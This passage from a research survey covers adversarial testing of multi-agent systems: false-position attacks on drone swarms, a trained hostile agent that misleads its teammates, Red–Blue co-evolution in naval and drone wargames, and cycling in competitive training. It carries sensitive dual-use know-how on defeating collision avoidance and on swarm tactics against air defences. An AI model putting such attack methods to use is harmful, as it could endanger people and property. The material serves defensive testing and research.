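Yao and colleagues built two tools to find missions with this weakness before anyone flies them. Both search for a pair of drones, one that receives the false position and another that the error endangers. The first tool, originally published as SwarmFuzz, runs the mission once without interference and builds a network of which drones influence which. It uses the network to rank the pairs, then adjusts the timing of the error step by step to bring the second drone closer to the obstacle.

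The newer tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, drops the network. It checks on which side the second drone passes the obstacle, first with no error and then with the longest error allowed. Let $f(T)$ be the drone's clearance when the error lasts for a time $T$, counted as positive on the right of the obstacle and negative on the left. If

$$f(0)\,f(T_{\max}) < 0,$$

the drone has changed sides. Provided that small changes in $T$ only ever cause small changes in its path, some duration in between must give a clearance of zero, which is a collision. The tool finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. The converse is less certain. A drone that passes on the same side in both runs is safe at the durations in between only if its clearance changes steadily in one direction, as the researchers assume.

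They tested both tools in simulation on two well-known control algorithms, named after Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, running 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and error size. A mission counted as vulnerable if the tool found an error in one drone's position that made another drone crash or stop making progress. The percentages are therefore the share of missions in which the tool found a weakness, not the chance that any given interference would succeed.

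The first tool found a weakness in 48.8% of the Vicsek missions on average and in none of the Olfati-Saber missions. It classifies a mission as resilient when its search finds no weakness, so it classified every Olfati-Saber mission as resilient. The newer tool then found weaknesses in 86.5% of Olfati-Saber missions and about 60% of Vicsek missions. It needed about four times as many simulations as the first tool on Vicsek because it tries every pair of drones.

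Larger swarms were vulnerable more often. With the larger of the two errors, the share of Vicsek missions that were vulnerable rose from 49% with five drones to 94% with fifteen. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, which leaves each drone less room to avoid a collision.

The two algorithms also failed in different ways. Vicsek puts more weight on keeping the formation than on avoiding obstacles, so the formation pulled its drones into the obstacle. Olfati-Saber has the opposite priority, but its drones still crashed, usually into one another. Some stopped in front of an obstacle, hemmed in by their neighbours, and other drones flew into them.

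Both algorithms used only satellite positioning to avoid collisions, and the simulations left out wind and used fixed obstacle layouts. A drone that could also detect the obstacle with a camera might not crash. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing the satellite position with readings from other sensors.

There is some evidence that false data can also disturb real drones. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that searches for false data that can defeat collision avoidance. It looks for attacks that need few false reports and small displacements, stay within normal sensor noise and remain consistent over time.

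The researchers tested two algorithms, ORCA and GLAS. In ORCA, each robot makes part of the effort to avoid a collision and relies on the other robot for the rest. GLAS uses a neural network that learned from a central planner's solutions. A single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide. Using two simulators and small Crazyflie drones, the researchers traced the failures to five design flaws. Both the handwritten rule and the learned policy were vulnerable, which suggests that training alone does not remove the problem.

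### A member that works against its team

A hostile member can do more than send out a wrong position, because its teammates respond to everything it does. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one member of a team to mislead the rest. The search is one-sided because only the hostile member is still learning. Its teammates' policies are neural networks that have already learned to cooperate and no longer change. The hostile member cannot access those networks or tamper with what its teammates observe, so it can influence them only through actions they can see.

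Its reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{harm}} + \lambda I.$$

The first term depends on the task. In a simulated battle, for example, it rises with the team's losses and falls with the enemy's. The second term, $I$, measures how much the hostile member changes its teammates' behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $I$.

A standard measure of influence is mutual information, which is high when the hostile member's action $a$ helps to predict a teammate's next action $v$. For a given state of the task and given actions by the teammates, it equals

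$$H(v) - H(v \mid a),$$

where $H$ stands for uncertainty. The hostile member can increase this quantity by fitting its own actions to what the teammate was going to do anyway. It would then be a good predictor with no influence at all. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term, which rewards prediction.

The remaining term would only reward the hostile member for making its teammates unpredictable, and unpredictable teammates may still do their job. Li and colleagues replaced it with a reward for pushing each teammate towards a particular action. A second learning agent, which sees the whole simulation, chooses these actions and receives a reward when the team does badly over the long run. This agent takes part only in training, and the hostile member later acts on its own observations.

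Learning the targets matters because the worst action for one member at one moment may do little harm to the group. In one battle in the video game StarCraft II, the targets led some units to take a longer route, so the team arrived in two parts and the first part faced the whole enemy force alone. Other targets led units to shoot at different enemies when they should have concentrated their fire.

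The method did more damage than four other learned attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Li and colleagues also tested it on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the other attacks, nine robots gathered as usual while the hostile one drove away. Under the new attack, one of the nine joined the hostile robot, while the other eight still gathered correctly. The difference in score was statistically significant over ten runs per method.

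The hostile member may not have caused all of this damage by misleading its teammates. It has also stopped doing its own job, and the team might have done nearly as badly if that member had broken down or moved at random. The scores do not separate these effects. In the gathering task, the harm score is based on the distances between all the robots, including the hostile one. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and the hostile robot is in 9 of them. It can increase the distance in all 9 just by leaving. If one other robot goes with it, the number of pairs that move farther apart rises to 16, and only that increase is evidence of influence.

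The same doubt applies more strongly to six of the twelve simulated tasks, in which each agent controls part of a single simulated body that has to move as fast as it can. A body with one useless joint will be slow whatever the other joints do. Comparing the method with other learned attacks cannot resolve this doubt, because those attacks all take a member away from the team too.

Influence alone can do great damage in some settings. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that belong to neither side and never interact directly with the team. The team loses no member, yet its win rate fell by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. The presence of extra units does not explain all of this drop, because on one map bystanders trained with a more conventional reward cut the win rate by only 20%,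 compared with 80% for the new method. On another map, however, both cut it by 90%. The teams and the attack differed from those in Li and colleagues' tasks, so the result does not show how much of the damage in those tasks came from influence.

Finding that out calls for a control experiment. The tester repeats the same missions, from the same starting positions, with the hostile member replaced by one that is absent, one that stands still and one that acts at random. The score should cover only the other members' performance. If $V$ is the average score, the damage splits into two parts:

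$$V_{\text{normal}} - V_{\text{hostile}} = (V_{\text{normal}} - V_{\text{control}}) + (V_{\text{control}} - V_{\text{hostile}}).$$

The first bracket is the harm from losing a useful member, and the second is the extra harm from being misled. No single replacement is a perfect control. An absent member leaves the others in a situation they may never have met in training, a motionless one can block their way, and one that acts at random can run into them. The cautious choice is to use whichever replacement does the most damage. If the second bracket is then small, the designers should add spare members or reduce the team's dependence on any one member. If it is large, spare members will not be enough, and the designers need to change how the members react to one another.

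## Improving both sides in turn

Ranjeet and colleagues evolved a Red tactic, retuned the Blue patrol to stop it, and ended there. A designer could repeat the process, each time searching for another Red tactic that gets through and retuning the patrol again. Co-evolution automates this exchange, so each side tests the other.

### The co-evolutionary loop

The simplest version keeps two populations, one of Blue policies and one of Red policies. Hingston, Ranjeet and colleagues (2012), in *A Multimodal Problem for Competitive Coevolution*, set it out as a short loop:

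1. Fill both populations with starting policies, usually random ones.
2. Play Blue policies against Red policies, using a fixed rule for who meets whom.
3. Score each policy on the results of its own meetings.
4. Build a new population for each side by copying policies, with high scorers more likely to be picked, and mutate some of the copies.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of generations.

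In their version every Blue meets every Red, and a policy's score is its average result. With $M$ Red policies in the population, a Blue policy $b$ scores

$$F(b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} V(b, r_j).$$

Red's scores are likewise averages over the Blue population, and both populations change in every generation. O'Reilly and colleagues describe an alternating version, in which new attackers face the current defenders and then new defenders face the updated attackers.

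A search can also score each policy by its worst result against any one opponent instead of its average. Suppose one Blue policy always beats nine of ten Reds and always loses to the tenth, while another wins 80% of its runs against each. The first has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8, but its worst result is 0, compared with 0.8 for the second. Scoring by worst result would keep the second, which is usually what a designer worried about weaknesses wants. But the worst result comes from runs against only one opponent, so a few unlucky runs can distort it badly.

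### Who meets whom

The pairing rule largely determines how much computation each generation takes. If each side has $N$ policies and each meeting takes $m$ runs, one-against-one pairing needs $Nm$ runs per generation and all-against-all pairing needs $N^2m$. With 40 policies a side and 20 runs per meeting, one-against-one pairing needs 800 runs and all-against-all needs 32,000.

One-against-one pairing needs few runs, but a policy's ranking depends heavily on which opponent it happens to meet. A mediocre Blue that meets a weak Red can outrank a good Blue that meets a strong one. More runs per pairing would only give a more precise result against the same opponent, so each policy needs to meet more opponents. O'Reilly and colleagues mention compromises such as tournaments, or a grid on which each policy meets only its neighbours. If each policy met five opponents, the example would need 4,000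 runs per generation.

All-against-all pairing is practical only with a fast simulator. *Towards Balanced Wargames* (Raj, McKendrick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple two-dimensional game of shoreline defence, written for the study, that runs quickly enough to simulate every pairing in every generation. Earlier work on attack and defence by some of the same researchers replaced a slow simulator with a statistical approximation, so the results depended on how good the approximation was. In the new game, seven numbers describe an attack and fifteen describe a defence, and the two sides take turns to adapt in short cycles. The aim is to make the game fair rather than to list Blue's flaws, but the search works in the same way.

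### Two learners with a moving target

Reinforcement learning usually has one network per side instead of a population. In alternating self-play, one network is frozen while the other trains against it, and then they swap roles. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play this way. In simultaneous self-play, the newest versions of both networks play each other and update together. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that pursue and evade one another, uses simultaneous updates as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

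Each side's opponent is part of the environment it is learning about. Suppose Red attacks from the north, and Blue's network shifts towards posting its defenders there because that works. Red then learns to attack from the south, and Blue loses the site because its defenders are still in the north. Standard learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same situation will keep having the same chances of success, which isn't true when the opponent is also learning.

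It also makes the training scores hard to read. If $b_t$ and $r_t$ are the two policies at step $t$, the change in Blue's score over one step is

$$V(b_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) - V(b_t, r_t) = \big[V(b_{t+1}, r_t) - V(b_t, r_t)\big] + \big[V(b_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) - V(b_{t+1}, r_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is Blue's gain from its own learning, and the second is Blue's loss from Red's learning. A training curve plots only the total, so a flat curve could mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that neither has learnt anything.

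Alternating updates keep the second bracket at zero during Blue's turn, so Blue has a fixed problem to solve, but it may tailor itself to one frozen opponent. Very short turns are close to simultaneous updates, while very long ones let each side approach a best response to a policy that is about to change.

According to *AgilePE*, the shifting opponent in simultaneous training causes policies to oscillate and forget what they had learnt. Jiang likewise found that a Blue swarm took much longer to learn its mission against a changing population of Reds. But Jiang's system also varied Blue's reward during training, so the changing Reds may account for only part of the delay.

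A more direct comparison comes from wind farm control. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that turns two turbines to reduce the effect of one's wake on the other, while an adversary falsified the sensor readings within set limits. In the alternating scheme, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and each turn lasted 250,000 time steps. Against the worst adversary in the final comparison, the best controller from this scheme produced about 8% more power than the turbines would without coordinated control. The other controllers' worst results were losses of 32% and 39%. When the controller and adversary trained simultaneously, the adversary came to dominate.

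This is only limited evidence for training the two sides in turn. The farm had two turbines and no turbulence, each pairing ran under five wind conditions, and the simultaneous scheme trained in one simulation at a time while the alternating scheme used six. The alternating scheme also did not improve steadily. Its sixth controller could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and its ninth could no longer work with accurate readings. Quick and colleagues singled out the seventh controller as robust, and keeping only the last one would have discarded it.

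### Five rounds of attack and defence at sea

Lauren, Silwood and colleagues (2009), in *Team 1*, applied the alternating method to protecting a ship. They used the MANA simulator and Automated Co-Evolution (ACE), a two-sided framework from DSO National Laboratories. A Blue frigate and two small scout boats escort a lightly armed troop carrier among more than 30 neutral vessels. Seven fast Red craft attack, four with rocket-propelled grenades and three as suicide boats. Blue may open fire only when a craft comes within 500 metres, because the researchers assumed that its intentions would be unclear before then. Red succeeds if it does any damage to the carrier.

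A Blue plan consisted of three numbers: how widely the scout boats spread out, how aggressively the frigate went for the attackers, and how closely it stayed with the carrier. A Red plan had fourteen numbers, which set a starting position and a waypoint for each craft. In each of five rounds, ACE first searched for a better Blue plan and then for a Red plan to beat it. Each search ran for up to six generations with a population of 40 and played each plan 20 times. Blue tried to minimise the carrier's average losses and Red tried to maximise them, with Red's own losses as a tie-breaker.

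One set of five rounds took about 28,000 runs and 20 hours on a computing cluster. The "comparison size" was set to 1, which suggests that each plan faced a single opposing plan. Playing every one of 40 Blue plans against every one of 40 Red plans would have used more than the entire budget in one generation.

Lauren and colleagues repeated the process for two variants of the scenario. In one, four craft came from the north and three from the south. In the other, the frigate could not use its main gun or close-in weapon, to represent a case where the risk to bystanders ruled them out. The table gives the carrier's average losses after each side's turn.

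| Round | Baseline: after Blue, after Red | Split attack: after Blue, after Red | Weakened frigate: after Blue, after Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.80, 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, 0.85 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| 3 | 0, 0.35 | 0.05, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| 4 | 0, 0.35 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| 5 | 0, 0.40 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 |

There is only one carrier, so a loss of 0.95 corresponds to 19 runs out of 20.

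In the baseline, Blue surprised the researchers by having the frigate follow behind the fleeing carrier. From there it could watch over the carrier and had room to separate the attackers and deal with them one at a time. Red responded with saturation attacks, either closing in with every craft at once or sending waves to overwhelm the frigate so that at least one craft could slip past. From the third round on, these attacks succeeded less than half the time, and Lauren and colleagues concluded that Blue had found a stable defence.

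The drop from 0.85 to 0.35 is too large to be chance over 20 runs, but Blue's improvement may not explain all of it. Each Red search had only a few generations to find good values for fourteen numbers, and the later searches may have missed a better attack. The zeros also call for some caution, because a plan that loses the carrier in one run out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a loss.

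Splitting the attack gave Red a decoy tactic. The larger group drew the frigate north, and the rest went around it to reach the unprotected carrier. Blue could reduce its losses against any particular version of this attack, but Red always found another that succeeded in at least 90% of runs.

With the weakened frigate, Blue never got the losses below 0.80. Lauren and colleagues suggested that Blue might need extra capabilities if sea trials showed that a frigate's weapons worked poorly against small craft. This result is useful to a designer, who can look to the equipment when no tactic seems to be enough. However, the search could vary only three numbers for Blue, and one of them controlled the scout boats, which turned out not to matter much. With a wider encoding, the search might have found a better defence.

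### Why the last side to move does better

Lauren and colleagues called the results of the baseline and the split attack cyclic. The losses do rise and fall, but they would do so whether or not either side ever returned to an old tactic. Let $L(b, r)$ be the carrier's average loss, and let $b_k$ and $r_k$ be the plans from round $k$. Blue chooses $b_k$ to reduce the loss against $r_{k-1}$, and Red then chooses $r_k$ to increase it against $b_k$. As long as each search does at least as well as keeping the side's previous plan,

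$$L(b_k, r_{k-1}) \le L(b_{k-1}, r_{k-1}) \quad\text{and}\quad L(b_k, r_{k-1}) \le L(b_k, r_k).$$

The loss therefore falls or stays level on every Blue turn, and rises or stays level on every Red turn. The side that moves last has an advantage because its opponent cannot yet respond.

The same zigzag would appear whether each side kept returning to a few tactics, as in rock-paper-scissors, or each new plan beat every earlier opponent. Telling these apart requires comparing the plans themselves or running matches between early and late ones. The zigzag does show that the searches had not settled on a pair of plans that neither side could improve on, because the losses would then have levelled off.

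The result also depends on where the designer stops. After Blue's fifth turn, the baseline defence had a perfect score, but one more Red search raised the losses to 0.40. The 0.40 figure is more informative for a Blue plan.

### Finding a strategy together with its counter

Hingston and Preuss designed their algorithm around this need. They argued that red teaming differs enough from other uses of co-evolution to justify special methods, because analysts want to understand the options open to each side, which a single winning policy does not show. The new algorithm evolves strong strategies and, at the same time, the counter-strategies most dangerous to them. In the frigate example, it would ideally return the trailing escort paired with the saturation attack, while an ordinary Blue search would return the escort and a loss of zero.

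Each Blue strategy $b$ comes with a strong Red reply $\hat r(b)$, so the analyst can compare strategies by $V(b, \hat r(b))$ instead of by their scores against whichever Red preceded them. The reply also shows where the strategy is weak. Hingston and Preuss tested the algorithm on an abstract problem with some deliberately difficult features, which it solved well, and on a practical red-teaming scenario, where they judged its results useful.

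Analysts may also need several strong strategies for each side. In the 2012 study, Hingston and colleagues built an artificial game with five equally good strategies per side and checked how many of them a search could find. They used 50 policies per side and 300 generations, and repeated each setting 60 times. The plain loop tends to fill a population with near-copies of one solution. Fitness sharing counteracts this by dividing each policy's score by a measure of how many similar policies the population contains.

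Fitness sharing only slightly raised the best policies' average payoff against a sample of mostly strong opponents, from about 0.56 to 0.58, where roughly 0.6 was the most they could expect. Its effect on variety was much clearer. At low mutation rates, the versions with sharing were far better at finding several of the five strategies at once, but this advantage disappeared at high mutation rates. Adding an archive of earlier winners brought a further small gain.

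### Scores from one-sided and two-sided searches

If two-sided search is harder on both sides, both should score lower. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, using computer-network defence rather than drones or ships. Five Blue agents guard parts of a simulated network while up to six Red agents try to disrupt it. Whenever an ordinary user cannot work, Blue loses points and Red gains them, so Blue's best possible score is zero.

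The researchers evolved Blue against a fixed Red, evolved Red against a fixed Blue, and then evolved both together. They tried four combinations of algorithm and encoding. Some policies were tables giving the probability of each action in each state, and others were short programs. One version used a language model to mutate the programs.

In all four combinations, one-sided search reached higher peak scores and held them longer. Co-evolution reduced the highs and lows on both sides and made scores fluctuate. A population's best score could fall even when the algorithm kept the best policy unchanged, because that policy now faced different opponents.

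The co-evolved Blues' lower scores do not show that co-evolution produced weaker teams, because these Blues faced opponents that were evolving to beat them. Against the fixed Red, some randomly generated Blue policies already achieved the perfect score of zero, so that opponent could neither test the best Blues nor help them improve. The lower scores also do not prove that the co-evolved Blues were more robust. Hemberg and colleagues ran no tests against opponents from outside the training runs and listed this as a limitation. A test like Jiang's, with new Reds against frozen Blue teams, would be needed to settle the question.

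The experiment was also small, with ten policies in each population, two runs per match and six repetitions of each experiment. Even so, co-evolution took 200 runs per generation because every policy faced every policy in the opposing population, whereas testing ten policies against one fixed opponent would take 20. A fair comparison of the two methods should therefore give them the same number of runs rather than the same number of generations.

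### Adaptive Red forces in military programmes

Military organisations have tried to bring adaptive opponents into larger simulations. In army wargames, people usually play Red with long-established techniques. *Constructive Machine-learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* (COMBAT), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, aimed to model a Red brigade that would adapt to Blue's actions, produce several possible courses of action and give reasons for its recommendations. This was meant to push Blue's human players to develop new tactics.

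DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a synopsis from the Pentagon's operational testing office, sets out the same aims. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. Neither account includes results, so neither shows whether the adaptive Red found tactics that human players had missed or whether Blue improved by facing it.

Germany's GhostPlay project has published more. The armed forces' centre for digitalisation and technology research, dtec.bw, commissioned it in 2021. According to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023), the company 21strategies led the project with the sensor maker Hensoldt, the Bundeswehr University in Hamburg and a Swiss consultancy. A COVID-19 recovery package funded it.

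GhostPlay trains agents in a detailed simulation of terrain, weather, sensors and weapons. Whenever one side finds a successful policy, the other side learns to counter it, a method the developers call counterplay. *Are You REDy?*, a 2026 article funded by dtec.bw, describes the aim as policies that an opponent cannot exploit.

The main public results come from Wild Hornets, a study with the German army's concept developers in which a drone swarm attacks a ground-based air defence. Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, in *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success needs tactics"), drew on more than 1.2 million simulation runs. They found that 12 to 16 drones that divided the work among themselves were more likely to succeed than 100 that could not. *Are You REDy?* reports that such coordination raised a swarm's success against an automated defence from four missions in ten to eight in ten.

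These figures measure how much coordination added against a given defence. To support the claim about exploitation, they would need to measure how much of that advantage remained once the defence had learnt to respond. *Are You REDy?* also reports that the learned Red forces found potential vulnerabilities in real air defence systems. The simulation used only open, unclassified information, so some of those weaknesses could exist only in the model.

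In May 2024, GhostPlay's developers transferred parts of the Wild Hornets tactics to a real drone swarm and flew it in a live demonstration at an air base in Erding. The demonstration showed that the software could control real aircraft, but Borchert and colleagues give no success rate for the flights. At the time, they were waiting for approval of an extension to cover naval operations in 2025 and 2026. Janes has since reported that the marine technology company Atlas Elektronik is leading a naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA, which will simulate swarms of uncrewed boats and aircraft.

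## Why beating the latest opponent need not be progress

A two-sided search keeps a new policy if it does well against the current opponents. A side can pass that test in every round without improving overall, because a tactic that beats the current opponent may lose to one the search dropped a few rounds earlier.

### Three tactics that beat one another in a circle

Suppose two equal swarms fight, each committed beforehand to one of three tactics. Massing sends all the drones in together, splitting sends groups from several sides, and screening spreads the drones out in a wide line. In this invented example, massing beats splitting by destroying the groups one at a time, splitting beats screening by going round the ends of the line, and screening beats massing by closing in around it. The better tactic in each pairing wins with probability 0.7. The table gives the chance that the row's tactic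 beats the column's.

| | Massing | Splitting | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massing | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Splitting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Screening | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called intransitivity. Suppose a search starts with massing and repeatedly looks for the best response to its current tactic. It finds screening, then splitting, then massing again, and continues in the same order forever. This return to earlier tactics is called cycling. Each new champion beats the last one 70% of the time, so the training log records a success in every round. But the hundredth champion is massing, as the first was, and every champion wins only 30% of the time against its counter.

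A swarm that picks one of the three tactics at random, with equal chances, does better. Whatever the opponent chooses, it wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5.$$

No other way of choosing can guarantee more, because an opponent using the same mixture would win half the time whatever tactics it faced. When both sides use the mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. The guarantee holds only if the opponent cannot tell which tactic is coming. If Red can watch Blue form up before choosing its own tactic, Blue's chance of winning falls back to 0.3.

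Strategies can beat one another in a cycle even when a better strategy exists. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players take turns subtracting 1 or 2 from a total that starts at 6, and a player who cannot move loses. The player who moves second can always win, yet three flawed strategies for this game beat one another in a cycle, whoever goes first.

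### Overall strength and particular matchups

Most contests are neither purely circular nor a simple ladder from weak to strong. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate the two components. They start by subtracting one half from each probability, so an even match scores zero:

$$\phi(v,w) = P(v \text{ beats } w) - \tfrac12.$$

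With the tactics in the same order as before, the table becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two sides changes only the sign. Now let the rating $f(v)$ be the average score of policy $v$ against every policy in the set, including itself. Any such table then splits into

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

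The difference in ratings is the transitive part, which reflects overall strength. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part. It averages zero across opponents for every policy, so a policy's gains against some opponents equal its losses against others.

All three ratings in the example are zero, and the table is entirely cyclic. If better equipment adds ten percentage points to massing's chances against both other tactics, it beats splitting 80% of the time and screening 40% of the time. Massing's rating rises to 1/15, and the other two fall to −1/30. The transitive part then gives massing an advantage of 0.1 over each of the others, while the cyclic part does not change.

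Massing has the highest rating, but screening still beats it 60% of the time, so the best responses still form a cycle. The equilibrium, which is the safest mixture of tactics, uses screening half the time, massing a third of the time and splitting a sixth of the time. A designer who chose the tactic with the best average would choose massing, even though the equilibrium uses screening more often.

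Ratings also depend on which policies are in the set. Adding a second copy of splitting to the original table would raise massing's rating from 0 to 0.05, although the contest would be the same. If screening were left out, massing would look like the better of two tactics, and the table would not show the circle. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a seemingly inferior policy may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

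A nonzero cyclic part does not prove that a cycle exists, either. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the policies have a clear order. Differences in ratings cannot reproduce these results, because A's margin over C would have to equal the sum of the other two margins, leaving a nonzero cyclic part. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo ratings, the system used in chess, fail to extract the transitive part of some simple transitive games. Checking directly for cycles of wins is safer than relying on either kind of summary.

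### Why gradual learning can circle the equilibrium

Jumping from one pure tactic to the next may seem to be the cause of the trouble, but small steps can have the same result. Let $x_i$ be the share of Blue's population that uses tactic $i$, and $y_i$ the share of Red's. In a standard model of evolution called replicator dynamics, a tactic spreads if it does better than its own population's average against the other side:

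$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ay)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ay\big], \qquad \dot y_i = y_i\big[(Ax)_i - y^{\mathsf T}Ax\big].$$

Here $(Ay)_i$ is the score of tactic $i$ against Red's current mixture, and $x^{\mathsf T}Ay$ is Blue's average score. Each column of $A$ adds up to zero, so the logarithms of Blue's three shares change at a combined rate of $-3x^{\mathsf T}Ay$. Red's average score is the negative of Blue's, so the logarithms of its shares change at a combined rate of $+3x^{\mathsf T}Ay$. The two rates cancel, and the product

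$$x_1x_2x_3\,y_1y_2y_3$$

never changes. This product is largest when every share is one third. Two populations that start anywhere else can never reach the equilibrium, however long they evolve, and keep moving around it instead.

Real algorithms take finite steps, which can make matters worse. In the disc game, another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, each policy is a point in a disc, and policy $v$ scores $v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$ against policy $w$. If both sides take a gradient step with step size $\eta$ to improve their own score, the sum of their squared distances from the centre grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$, so they spiral outwards until they reach the edge.

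Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, observed the circling in evolving populations. Two populations of 20 players competed at rock-paper-scissors for 256 generations, and each player had its own probabilities for the three moves. An almost perfectly even mixture of moves was available from the start, but the populations did not settle on it. At generation 120, the best player on one side always chose paper. Scissors took over on the other side within five generations, rock followed, and paper was back by about generation 165.

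More complicated contests have often behaved similarly. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution experiments is that populations abandon and later rediscover similar strategies.

### Where cycles are common and where they may fade

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in many games cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how much cycling occurs at that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because very bad strategies lose to almost everything and very good ones beat almost everything. In a game with this shape, cycles should become less common once tactics are strong enough.

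"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormously long. In a long game, a strategy can use its opening moves to signal which strategy it is, read its opponent's signal, and then play to win or lose according to a table fixed in advance. Any pattern of wins and losses is therefore possible, including a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in Go. However, these strategies lose some games on purpose, and no sensible training method would look for them. The proof also doesn't show that cycles get shorter among the strongest strategies.

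Evidence for the shape comes from samples of players. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and added some players that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture among all the players, set its members aside as the top layer, and repeated this with the remaining players. The middle layers were the largest.

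Human games are similar. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most intransitivity among players rated 1300 to 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 game records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Results from training on the sampled games also fit the idea. With small populations of stored opponents, training cycled through the same strategies, but above a critical population size it reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. In the disc game, no population was large enough to prevent cycling.

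The hypothesis also fails for Blotto, a game in which two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields. The layers keep growing towards the top because stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies. A swarm that must decide how many drones to send in each direction faces a similar problem, so its designers cannot assume that cycles will fade as its tactics improve, although none of this evidence comes from swarms.

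### Telling progress from cycling

A training curve can stay flat while both sides improve. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. A win rate can also rise without progress. In the three-tactic contest, Blue's win rate climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 whenever it counters Red's latest tactic, although Blue is only returning to a tactic it has used before. A score can also rise because the opponent has got worse.

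Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against opponents the policy has never faced. Training scores measure only local progress.

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a test for historical progress. The researcher saves the best policy on each side in every generation. After the run, each saved Blue plays the saved Reds from its own and all earlier generations, and the researcher plots the results as a grid of shaded squares. The table applies this idea to the three-tactic contest and to an imaginary contest with steady progress. In both, each champion beats the previous one 70% of the time. The progress column assumes the odds multiply with each round, as in the Elo model.

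| Opponent | Win rate if cycling | Win rate if progressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round earlier | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 rounds earlier | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 3 rounds earlier | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 rounds earlier | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Steady progress produces a smooth change of shade across the grid, and regular cycling produces diagonal stripes. Published grids are rarely this regular. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork like tartan. Some researchers had taken this patchwork as evidence of cycling.

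Cartlidge and Bullock tested that reading by giving their rock-paper-scissors players small programs that could react to an opponent's moves. The populations cycled irregularly and produced a tartan grid. But random drift also produced a tartan grid when the researchers gave every player an equal chance of reproducing, whatever its score.

A record of the moves distinguished selection from drift. Under selection, paper on one side always followed rock on the other, while under drift the moves came in no particular order. A swarm designer can likewise label each champion's tactic and check whether the labels repeat in the same order.

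The full set of matches for 100 generations requires 5,050 pairings, or 101,000 runs at 20 runs each. Saving only every tenth generation reduces this to 55 pairings and 1,100 runs. In the five-round frigate study, playing every Blue plan against every Red plan would have added only 500 runs to about 28,000 and shown whether the later plans still stopped the earlier attacks. Even beating every past opponent does not establish global progress, because a new opponent may use a tactic that neither side has tried.

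### When one side always wins

A search can also stall when one side always wins, because the results no longer provide any learning signal. Watson and Pollack studied this problem, called disengagement, in 2001. A game in which the bigger number wins is enough to show how it works.

Let each policy be a string of 100 ones and zeros, and let its strength be the number of ones. Blue wins if it is at least as strong as Red. Suppose that Blue's policies have about 70 ones and Red's about 20. Every Blue beats every Red, so selection does not favour a Blue with 75 ones over one with 65, and only random mutation changes the policies. Flipping one bit at random in a string with 70 ones removes a one 70% of the time, so Blue drifts down towards 50. Red drifts up towards 50 for the same reason.

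Blue's score stays perfect until the two populations meet again, but by then Blue has lost much of its strength. Losing an ability in this way is called forgetting. Cycling also causes forgetting, as when a swarm switches from massing to screening and can no longer beat an opponent that splits.

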